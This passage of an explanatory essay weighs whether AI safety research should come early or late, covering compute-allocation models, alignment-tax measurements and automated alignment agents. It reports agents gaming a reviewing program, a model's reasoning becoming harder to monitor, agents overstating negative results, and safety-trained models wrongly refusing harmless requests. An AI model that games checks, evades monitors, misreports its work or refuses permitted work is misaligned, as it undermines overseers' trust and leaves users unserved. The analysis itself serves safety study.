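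Gan tested a threefold increase, which is too small to reverse the result. If knowledge loses value over time, the case for waiting is stronger, because later research has less time to become obsolete. The ratio could rise in only one of Gan's tests, which combined the threefold increase with early knowledge losing half its protective effect by the end of the period. The result is therefore fairly robust to either change alone but not to both together. Both changes are plausible if methods for aligning weak systems work badly on strong ones.

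### How much front-loading achieves in the scenario

Gan compared plans that take the extra safety compute from customers and leave capability research at full speed. All figures are percentages:

| Plan | Safety share of compute | Risk if 75 at full speed | Risk if 25 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 throughout | 75 | 25 |
| Constant increase | 14.8 throughout | 57.7 | 16.3 |
| Front-loaded | More than 33 at first, falling to 5 | 51.0 | 13.8 |

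Most of the reduction comes from doing more safety research, not from doing it earlier. Of the 24-point drop from 75% to 51%, the constant increase accounts for about 17 points and better timing for about 7.

"Early" also refers more to capability than to the calendar. Under a simpler two-stage plan, safety research receives 25.8 per cent of compute until AI has covered 30 per cent of the distance to the endpoint, and 5 per cent afterwards. By Gan's formula for the speed of progress, the switch comes around month 12 of 18. The front-loaded plan in the table reaches its lowest safety share around month 15. A company following either plan would therefore spend heavily on safety research for most of the period.

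The two columns of risks are not independent evidence, because Gan assumed that safety research is proportionally as effective in one as in the other. The front-loaded plan therefore removes just under half of the total hazard in each. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the same example, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 per cent, the front-loaded plan would leave a risk of 58 per cent instead of 51. Like the savings in Goulder and Mathai's simulations, these figures depend largely on how productive the modeller assumed research to be.

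Safety research may achieve very little if it is much less productive than Gan assumes. When Gan made it only a quarter as productive and kept the underlying dangers the same, the risk was 97.9 per cent at full speed and 96.8 per cent with a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent.

The regulator can also take compute from capability research, which slows AI development. In the main case, each unit taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than a unit taken from customers, because knowledge has longer to build up. If the productivity of safety research were below about 16 per cent of the assumed level, this advantage would disappear, and slower progress would mainly prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

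Slowing capability research adds less than one percentage point to what the front-loaded plan achieves. If customers may lose three times as much service, it adds between 2 and 8 points, depending on how much of the compute freed at the end of the period they can use. Plans that slow capability research substantially do so mostly at the start. An early slowdown leaves more time for knowledge to accumulate before every later level of capability, and it prolongs exposure only to the weakest systems. This is nearly the opposite of Goulder and Mathai's case for postponing some abatement.

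### Growth models in which safety effort comes later

Some economists have reached the opposite conclusion about timing by studying how safety changes as a society grows richer. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a model from Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), in which inventors work on either ordinary or safety technology. As people in the model become wealthier, they accept slower growth in exchange for a better chance of survival.

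*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) extended this idea to risks that threaten all of humanity. In its model, consumption creates danger and spending on safety reduces it. As people consume more, extra consumption becomes less valuable and being alive to enjoy consumption becomes more valuable, so workers and scientists move towards safety. The speed of this shift depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

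Suppose γ is 2, and measure consumption, c, in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. The benefit of a year of life is then 1 − 1/c. Dividing this by the benefit of an extra unit of consumption gives the value of a year of life in units of consumption. A year of life is worth one year's consumption when c is 2, three years' when c is 4, and seven years' when c is 8. A richer person will therefore give up a much larger fraction of consumption to stay alive.

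Safety effort does not always rise in Aschenbrenner's model. If safety spending reduces danger exactly as strongly as consumption increases it, safety effort rises only if γ is above 1. If safety spending has the stronger effect and γ is low enough, the share of people working on safety eventually falls towards zero.

The value of γ explains much of the disagreement with Gan. At any date, 1 per cent of total compute provides 1 per cent of the possible services. If γ is below 1, an extra 1 per cent is worth more when people already have a lot, so customers lose least when compute is taken from them early. If γ is above 1, the reverse holds, and customers lose less when it is taken later. Gan's square-root assumption is equivalent to a γ of one half. Two of Gan's three forces disappear when γ is 1 and reverse when it is above 1, although the ratio then also depends on how the customers' share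 changes.

Gan cites estimates that raise doubts about a γ of one half. In the short run, when the price of using language models falls by 1 per cent, purchases rise by slightly more than 1 per cent. That implies a γ just below 1, which would make the two forces connected with customers weak. The response may be larger in the long run, which would mean a lower γ. If it isn't, the theoretical case for early safety compute depends mainly on the remaining hazard.

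That force depends on the danger ending. In Gan's model, the takeoff period ends, and new safety knowledge is of no use after that in the main case. In the growth models, danger can continue for as long as people use risky technology, so knowledge gained later can still be useful for a long time. The growth models also let safety research expand with the economy. Twice as many scientists make more discoveries even if the share working on safety stays the same, whereas in Gan's model only the share of compute matters.

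The growth models don't support delaying safety research. In these models, safety effort is low at first because people are poor and impatient, not because research will be easier later. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may already have technology that could destroy it but not yet be rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would then increase the danger at first but improve the chance of long-run survival, because society would become willing to pay for protection sooner.

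Clancy points to signs that rich countries have been moving towards safety for decades, including the growing share of research on health and the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research. This evidence is only correlational. Energy prices and policy, whose effects Popp and others tested with patent data, could also explain the rise in energy research.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives another reason why faster progress might be safer. If danger depends only on the current level of technology, a society that passes through each level in half the time faces half the total hazard. If the danger comes from making each advance, and rises in proportion to the speed of progress, speed has no direct effect on the total hazard. The paper's model has a single level of technology, with no separate stock of safety knowledge that grows while other technology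 stands still. Gan includes such a stock, so slowing down can reduce risk in Gan's model but not directly in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

The growth models also cover much longer periods. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a reader asked in 2019 why many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when people concerned about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, too short for ordinary economic growth to change how much a society will pay for safety. But with compute growing eightfold and quality tenfold over that period, customers with a constant share of compute would end up receiving 80 times as much AI service, so the growth models' mechanism could still matter.

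## Has safety research lowered the alignment tax so far?

Researchers have made some safeguards much cheaper, but nobody has tracked the alignment tax in a way that could show a steady fall. The clearest reduction is in the cost of running a filter that Anthropic uses to screen conversations. Researchers have also found ways to train models to refuse harmful requests with less damage to their other abilities, though they have mostly tested these on small models and against rival methods they set up themselves.

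### What a falling tax would look like

The price of solar power is easy to track because a watt in 1975 is the same as a watt in 2020. To track the alignment tax the same way, researchers would have to choose a standard of safety and a level of capability, then measure the smallest tax needed to reach both every year or two. They would count all three of Leike's taxes: weaker performance, development work and delay.

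Most published figures instead compare one model before and after one round of safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same difference without the floor at zero, so an improvement counts as a negative tax.

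Neither formula accounts for how safe the model became, so a developer could bring the tax to zero by doing no safety training. The formulas also measure the tax in test points, whereas a company would want to know how much it would cost to recover those points. Measuring the tax in extra compute, as Leike proposed, would show this, but few researchers have done so.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, come closer by treating the tax as a constraint. They look for the safest model whose general performance is at most ε below the original's. Showing that the tax has fallen would instead require holding safety fixed and measuring the tax over time.

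Niu and his colleagues, like Sun, Zhang and colleagues, start with models that developers have already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They therefore measure the alignment tax of adding more safety, and leave out any tax from the earlier training.

### Training on human feedback

The alignment method with the longest record is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the first model for outputs the second rates highly. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach systems to play simple video games and control simulated robots. Those systems had few other abilities to lose, so an alignment tax was barely a concern.

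An alignment tax appeared in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model, on human preferences to produce InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by continuing to train the model on ordinary text while training it on human preferences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of remedy uses more compute and gives developers more settings to tune, such as how much ordinary text to include.

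Anthropic found in the same year that the tax depended on a model's size. After training on human feedback, its small models did worse on many tests, while its largest models did as well as before or better.

OpenAI's remedy and Anthropic's finding have different implications for early research. Mixing in pretraining updates is an example of induced innovation, because researchers looked for a solution and found it. The effect of model size is closer to autonomous progress. Anthropic compared small and large models at about the same time, and companies were going to build larger models anyway.

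The tax persisted after 2022. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a study by Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback reduced models' ability to translate, understand texts and answer general questions. The best remedy they tried was to average the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from before and after the training, but this still left a slight loss.

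This history also concerns more than safety, because the people comparing answers rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness. A model that follows instructions better will do better on many tests.

### The tax on reasoning models

In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much capability such a model loses through safety training. They mainly used s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built by training an ordinary language model, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason.

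Huang and his colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses, going through them five times. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model thinks briefly, in a fixed form of words, and refuses at once. In SafeChain, it reasons at length first. The researchers then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science problems, and on 1,000 harmful questions that it had not seen:

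| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable but undid much of its earlier safety, so its developers had to train it for safety again. Safety training with DirectRefusal restored safety but left the model weaker at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training.

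The size of the tax depends heavily on the safety standard. A developer that accepts harmful answers to 31 per cent of these questions loses about 7 points of accuracy with SafeChain, while one that insists on less than 1 per cent loses about 31 points with DirectRefusal. A developer that switched from DirectRefusal to SafeChain could report that the tax had fallen by more than three quarters, even though it had only lowered its safety standard.

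Almost all of this tax is lost performance. On eight high-end chips, the training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

The 31-point loss is probably larger than a careful developer would have seen in 2025, because Huang and his colleagues trained the model only on safety examples, without mixing in other material as OpenAI had done three years earlier. The harmful-answer rate of 0.8 per cent may also make the model look safer than it was, because the questions in DirectRefusal and in the test came from related collections. The standard for what counts as harmful is debatable too, since one of the researchers' examples of a harmful request asks for a Spanish swear word.

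Results varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only 1 point on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO, by 8 points, and the share of LIMO's answers that were harmful rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, so the alignment tax brought no gain in safety. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's model lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. SafeChain's developers had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests they used.

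### Safety training that does less damage

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier attempts to reduce the tax by writing better safety examples, shortening the reasoning in them, or freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. Some of the newest methods instead change the direction of each training step.

Training adjusts a model in small steps, each in the direction that most improves some score. Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, safety improves fastest in the direction (3, −2), and general ability improves in the direction (0, 1). An ordinary safety step lowers the second number by 2, which harms general ability. If researchers remove that part, the step becomes (3, 0) and general ability stays the same, but the step's effect on safety falls from 3² + 2² = 13 units to 3 × 3 = 9. The developer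 avoids the loss of ability by accepting less safety or by training for longer.

Niu and his colleagues apply this idea to the model's internal calculations. They run 1,000 everyday, mathematical and programming prompts through the model and record how it represents them, in a matrix K. If W is a set of weights and Δ is the change that safety training makes to it, they require that ΔK = 0. Then

(W + Δ)K = WK

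so those weights process the recorded prompts as they did before. In practice, the condition holds only approximately.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, their method reduced harmful responses from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent on one test and from 34.2 to 16.8 per cent on another. The model's general knowledge score fell by only 0.2 points. Niu and colleagues write that the largest losses were 2.67 points, but their results include a 3-point loss, from 96.2 to 93.2, on a test of following instructions. Each training step took about 5 per cent longer than without any protection for general ability, and 22 per cent less time than with the usual protection, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original version. When the researchers protected a larger sample of prompts, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, as the two-number example would suggest.

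Their comparison with older methods is less informative. One of these, SafeRLHF, raised the Llama model's harmful responses on the first test from 7.5 to 41.3 per cent and cut its score in school mathematics from 75 to 52. Because SafeRLHF made the model both less safe and less capable, its results cannot show how much capability models used to lose when they were made safer.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove from each safety step any part that would affect a small set of general tasks. They also tested a remedy similar to OpenAI's, mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety training. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where higher scores are better:

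| Training | Resistance to harmful requests | Following instructions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | None |
| Safety examples only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 1 h 49 min |
| With general examples mixed in | 70.4 | 53.4 | 4 h 5 min |
| With adjusted steps | 87.4 | 63.0 | 2 h 56 min |

Adjusting the steps gave better results on both scores than mixing in general examples, and took 28 per cent less time. This may be only weak evidence that research has made an old remedy faster, because mixing in general examples left the model worse at following instructions than safety training alone, when it is meant to do the opposite. A team that had spent longer tuning the mixing method might have got better results from it.

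Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report an "average gain" of 42.7 per cent after two rounds of safety training on this model. This is the average percentage change over ten tests, some of safety and some of ability. Nearly 30 of the 42.7 points come from one safety test, where the score rose from 16 to 63.6. In the same experiment, general knowledge fell by 2.9 points and resistance to misleading wording by 5.2. A model could therefore have a large alignment tax and still show a large average gain, and the researchers advise readers to look at the individual results.

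In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues adjust a safety step only when it conflicts with better reasoning, and they claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. Their proof covers the direct effect of very small steps, and allows a remaining loss that grows with the square of the step size. They compared their method with STAR-1, an earlier one, on the same 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek:

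| Model | Safety, two tests | General ability, five tests | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 65.5% | 4.7% |
| After STAR-1 | 94.3% | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| After SAVeR² | 99.0% | 64.8% | 47.7% |

The loss of general ability falls from 4 points to 0.7, while safety improves slightly. Of the comparisons of training methods here, this comes closest to showing a lower tax at a fixed standard. But part of the tax has moved from wrong answers to wrongful refusals, which the five ability tests do not count. The model now refuses nearly half of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Extra training reduced that to 22.3 per cent but lowered safety to 96.1 per cent.

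Some ordinary losses also remain. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. For the largest model the researchers trained, with 671 billion parameters, the general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Alignment work may also come to take less of researchers' time. In a short notice on its website, Anthropic reports that Claude, working autonomously, found fixes for ten categories of alignment failure without degrading capabilities.

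### The running cost of a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate filters that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons, and leave the model itself unchanged. Their alignment tax is easier to express in Leike's terms because it is mainly the extra compute needed each time somebody uses the model.

An early prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter was too expensive and refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The version that Anthropic described in February 2025 added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which the company released in January 2026, presents a successor that adds about 1 per cent. Leike estimates that a 10 per cent tax may be prohibitive for some companies, so this reduction could determine whether a company uses such a filter.

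Anthropic measured the two percentages with different models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute, so the change of model could account for some of the drop. Other figures suggest that most of the drop comes from a more efficient filter. An intermediate version used 50 per cent more compute than the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, reports a 40-fold reduction from that version. The final system would then need 1.5 / 40, or about 4 per cent, of the compute of the original. That would reduce the original 23.7 per cent to just under 1 per cent, close to what Anthropic reports. Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

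The fall in wrongful refusals is less certain. The 2025 filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The new filter refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests over a month of real use, which Anthropic calls an 87 per cent drop. For the technical paper, the researchers rebuilt the old system and compared refusals in each system's first week of use. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, gives the old system's rate in that comparison as 0.073 per cent. If that is correct, refusals fell by only about a third.

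This is the best evidence that research has reduced the burden of a safeguard, but the safeguard is narrow. It blocks certain kinds of content and does not affect what the model is trying to do, which is what Christiano's definition of alignment is about.

### The comparison with solar power

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, explicitly compared alignment to clean energy in a 2025 essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. The cost of solar power fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents, which AE Studio credits to sustained investment in research. It expects early investment to reduce the cost of alignment in the same way. It also cites ten research papers to argue that alignment often makes models better, so the tax may be negative.

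A negative alignment tax is different from a falling one. An alignment method that improves a product immediately is worth using even if nobody learns anything from it. The case for buying expensive solar panels in the 1970s, by contrast, depended on making later ones cheaper. AE Studio's comparison with solar power concerns falling costs, but most of its examples are of better performance today.

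By AE Studio's own descriptions, three of the ten examples deal directly with alignment. Aligner is a small additional model that corrects another model's answers to make them more helpful, honest and harmless, though running it also takes compute. Another method trains models to balance several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Lin and colleagues, whose work on averaging weights is also on the list, measured an alignment tax and found a way to reduce it, but not to make it negative.

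Two examples could belong to either category. One makes models more accurate when they answer questions from retrieved documents, and the other gives developers more precise control over a model's output.

The remaining five mainly improve performance, so a company with no interest in safety would want all of them. Shepherd is a model that criticises other models' answers. Three methods improve mathematical reasoning by having models check their own work, learn from critiques of wrong solutions, or receive feedback on each step. In the last, a model solves planning problems by repeatedly combining and refining its own answers.

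Each of the ten compares a new method with the alternatives available at one date, so none shows a tax falling over time. AE Studio also quotes Anthropic's 2022 statement that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models", but that describes how the tax varied with model size.

If alignment does pay for itself, the case for early public support is weaker in one respect, because companies have a commercial reason to do the research anyway. AE Studio wants governments to fund neglected alignment research and reward companies that adopt the best methods. It could reply, as Goulder does for clean technology, that companies still do too little research because competitors share the benefit. A reader of its essay asked whether governments could tell real safety work from relabelled capability research. That would be difficult, since half of AE Studio's own examples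 are hard to tell apart from capability research.

AE Studio also accepts that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. Even if the alignment tax from these methods fell as fast as the price of solar power, the tax for much more powerful AI might not.

### Is there a learning curve?

To draw a learning curve, researchers need the cost of meeting a fixed standard at several dates and a measure of the experience or research behind each cost. The figures for Anthropic's filter come closest, but they cover only two dates and include no measure of either experience or research.

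The speed of the fall also suggests research-driven innovation more than gradual learning by doing. The technical paper's figures imply that the filter's compute fell by a factor of 27, which would take nearly 15 doublings of experience at a learning rate of 20 per cent. Anthropic did it in about a year, mainly by redesigning the system, although the researchers learned what they needed to change by testing the first version.

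Some economic models of AI assume a learning curve instead of measuring one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses

cost per unit of output = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data used in safety training, b is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, and β measures how quickly it does so. If β is 0.3, halving the avoidable cost takes about ten times as much data. The formula describes how accidents become less common as one company collects more data. It does not show whether a given level of safety becomes cheaper as the field gains knowledge. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. To achieve that in practice, he suggests methods such as the one developed by Niu and colleagues.

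A better test would separate the effect of research from the effect of larger models. Researchers could apply a method from 2022 and one from 2026 to the same model, tune both until they reached the same level of safety and the same rate of wrongful refusals, and measure how much compute it took to recover any lost ability. The difference would be research's contribution. They could then apply the 2022 method to models of different sizes to see how much of the fall in the alignment tax would have happened without new methods. The comparison between STAR-1 and SAVeR² is a start, but the two methods reached different levels on both measures.

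Even a well-measured curve might not hold when companies start building a different kind of AI. Huang and colleagues found an alignment tax of 7 to 31 points in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, whereas extending Anthropic's 2022 results would have predicted little or no tax for large models by 2025. Their training method was crude, but the model needed safety training because reasoning training had undone much of what earlier developers had done to make it safe.

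## Would safety research be cheaper or better if it came later?

Some safety research would be cheaper if it came later. AI agents can already find fixes for well-understood alignment failures far more cheaply than people can, which is a reason to postpone that work. They are much worse at open-ended research, and somebody has to be able to check what they produce. The case for waiting therefore depends on the kind of research and on how soon dangerous systems might arrive.

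### The case for waiting

In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. For example, someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might then find that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

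AI's later history partly supports him. Every measurement of the alignment tax in the previous section required a capable language model, and none existed in 2014. Theorists could study AI safety in general at that time, but they had no way to discover that training a language model to reason undoes some of its safety training.

Later researchers may also have more money and colleagues. Some people working to make AI more capable argue that leading scientists will turn to alignment once there is a misaligned system to study, and that companies will then have an obvious commercial reason to pay for the work.

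People who wait for AI to do safety research are relying on capability research that companies are funding anyway, so from their point of view the improvement in tools is autonomous. The planner in Goulder and Mathai's model also waits for better tools, but pays for the research that produces them.

### AI researchers at $4 an hour

An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 provides good evidence for waiting. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes and receive a score. It could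 also see what the other four had tried.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined three to five tests by taking a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on just one test.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

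For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $128 for that long, excluding the chips and the literature survey. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

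The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic contrasts 85 per cent for the agents with 20 per cent for the researchers, but the 20 per cent is an average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 65 to 70 per cent. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of them.

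Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. When they published the work as a paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they dropped "Reliably" from the title and described the human ideas as "one-shot".

The fixes came with an alignment tax. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

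Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it found a method that used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been trying to do well on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training. If the result holds up, a company could leave much of its routine safety training to AI.

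### How long safety knowledge lasts

Early research is also worth less if its results go out of date. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a test from March 2026 in which OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The models mostly failed, which suggested that they would also find it hard to hide their plans.

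Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast, a news site, reports that control over written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

Monitoring still has some use. OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. It also says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text.

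A change of design can make safety knowledge obsolete even if little time has passed. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Forkast links this design to Astra's less readable reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Developers had some warning, since a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called monitoring a model's reasoning "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

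There is little evidence on how much early alignment research is still in use, but Anthropic's experiment offers some. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper. On power-seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with another method from 2023. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the agents' score on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

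Each of those scores comes from a single run, so part of the fall may be due to chance. In a similar comparison, the complete system scored only 23.3 per cent. The agents may also have used familiar methods out of habit. When the researchers accepted only novel proposals for sycophancy and power-seeking, the agents did as well or better on the tests they were trying to improve. A paper from 2023 was only three years old, so its survival is weak evidence about work done a decade earlier.

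### Research with no score to improve

The agents in Anthropic's experiment always had a numerical score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without one. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

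They rejected both, scoring one at 2 out of 6 and the other at 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had suggested hypotheses close to the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors had found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

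Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found similar faults. Companies have released stronger models since then, and even experts are bad at predicting what AI won't be able to do. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents didn't.

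OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In the previous six months, the agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

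OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system may make safety research cheaper, but it would also speed up capability research and so may bring dangerous systems sooner, which weakens the case for postponing safety research for two years. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

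### Checking what AI researchers produce

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research to AI could lead people to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding whether good results on today's tests mean that a much more capable system is safe.

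Training can make this worse. If developers reward an AI for research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. An AI may also make errors that no human researcher would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine. Suppose five studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all five miss the flaw whenever it is false, they will all miss it at least once in 20 cases. Copies of one AI model share their training, so their errors are likely to overlap more than those of five human teams.

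In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because a company may discover the error only after it has released the system.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing failures that people had already learned to measure. They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The same check might catch less with a model whose reasoning is harder to read, so later AI labour could cost more to supervise even if it costs less to hire. Teams of agents may need closer supervision, since Anthropic's *Alignment Science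 Blog* reports that they produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some research may take many years however many people work on it. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave an example in 2022 in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that a large group can do at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before.

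In Soares's example, even ten thousand researchers would need 25 years to do the safety research. If powerful AI were 26 years away, they would have a year to spare, but AI progress that brought it two years closer would leave them a year short. Soares used the example to object to safety research that also speeds up capabilities. It is equally an argument against waiting, because hiring more researchers later can make up for lost person-years but not for lost time.

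Soares expected theoretical work to be the slowest, citing general relativity and parts of modern mathematics, where somebody had to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Critics replied that theory is unusual in this respect, and that engineering often advances quickly when many people join, as it does in wartime. Defenders of his view answered that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Soares's figure of 25 years is an illustration. Ord also thought some research has to happen in stages, but he found business examples that suggested a couple of years at most.

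AI might shorten the stages by thinking faster than people. At fifty times human speed, 25 years of thought would take six months. But the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not use extra time to think more deeply. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

Building a field also takes years. Ord thought that an hour spent early on attracting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later, and that correcting a mistaken direction early helps. Money, influence and trained people also remain useful even if the danger differs from what anyone expected. He therefore recommended that people spend about a decade growing the field and improving its direction, and leave most specific research for later. He supported some early technical research where it would show whether a risk was real or win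 the respect of other scientists. That decade is now over, so his essay no longer gives much reason to postpone technical work.

### When nobody knows the date

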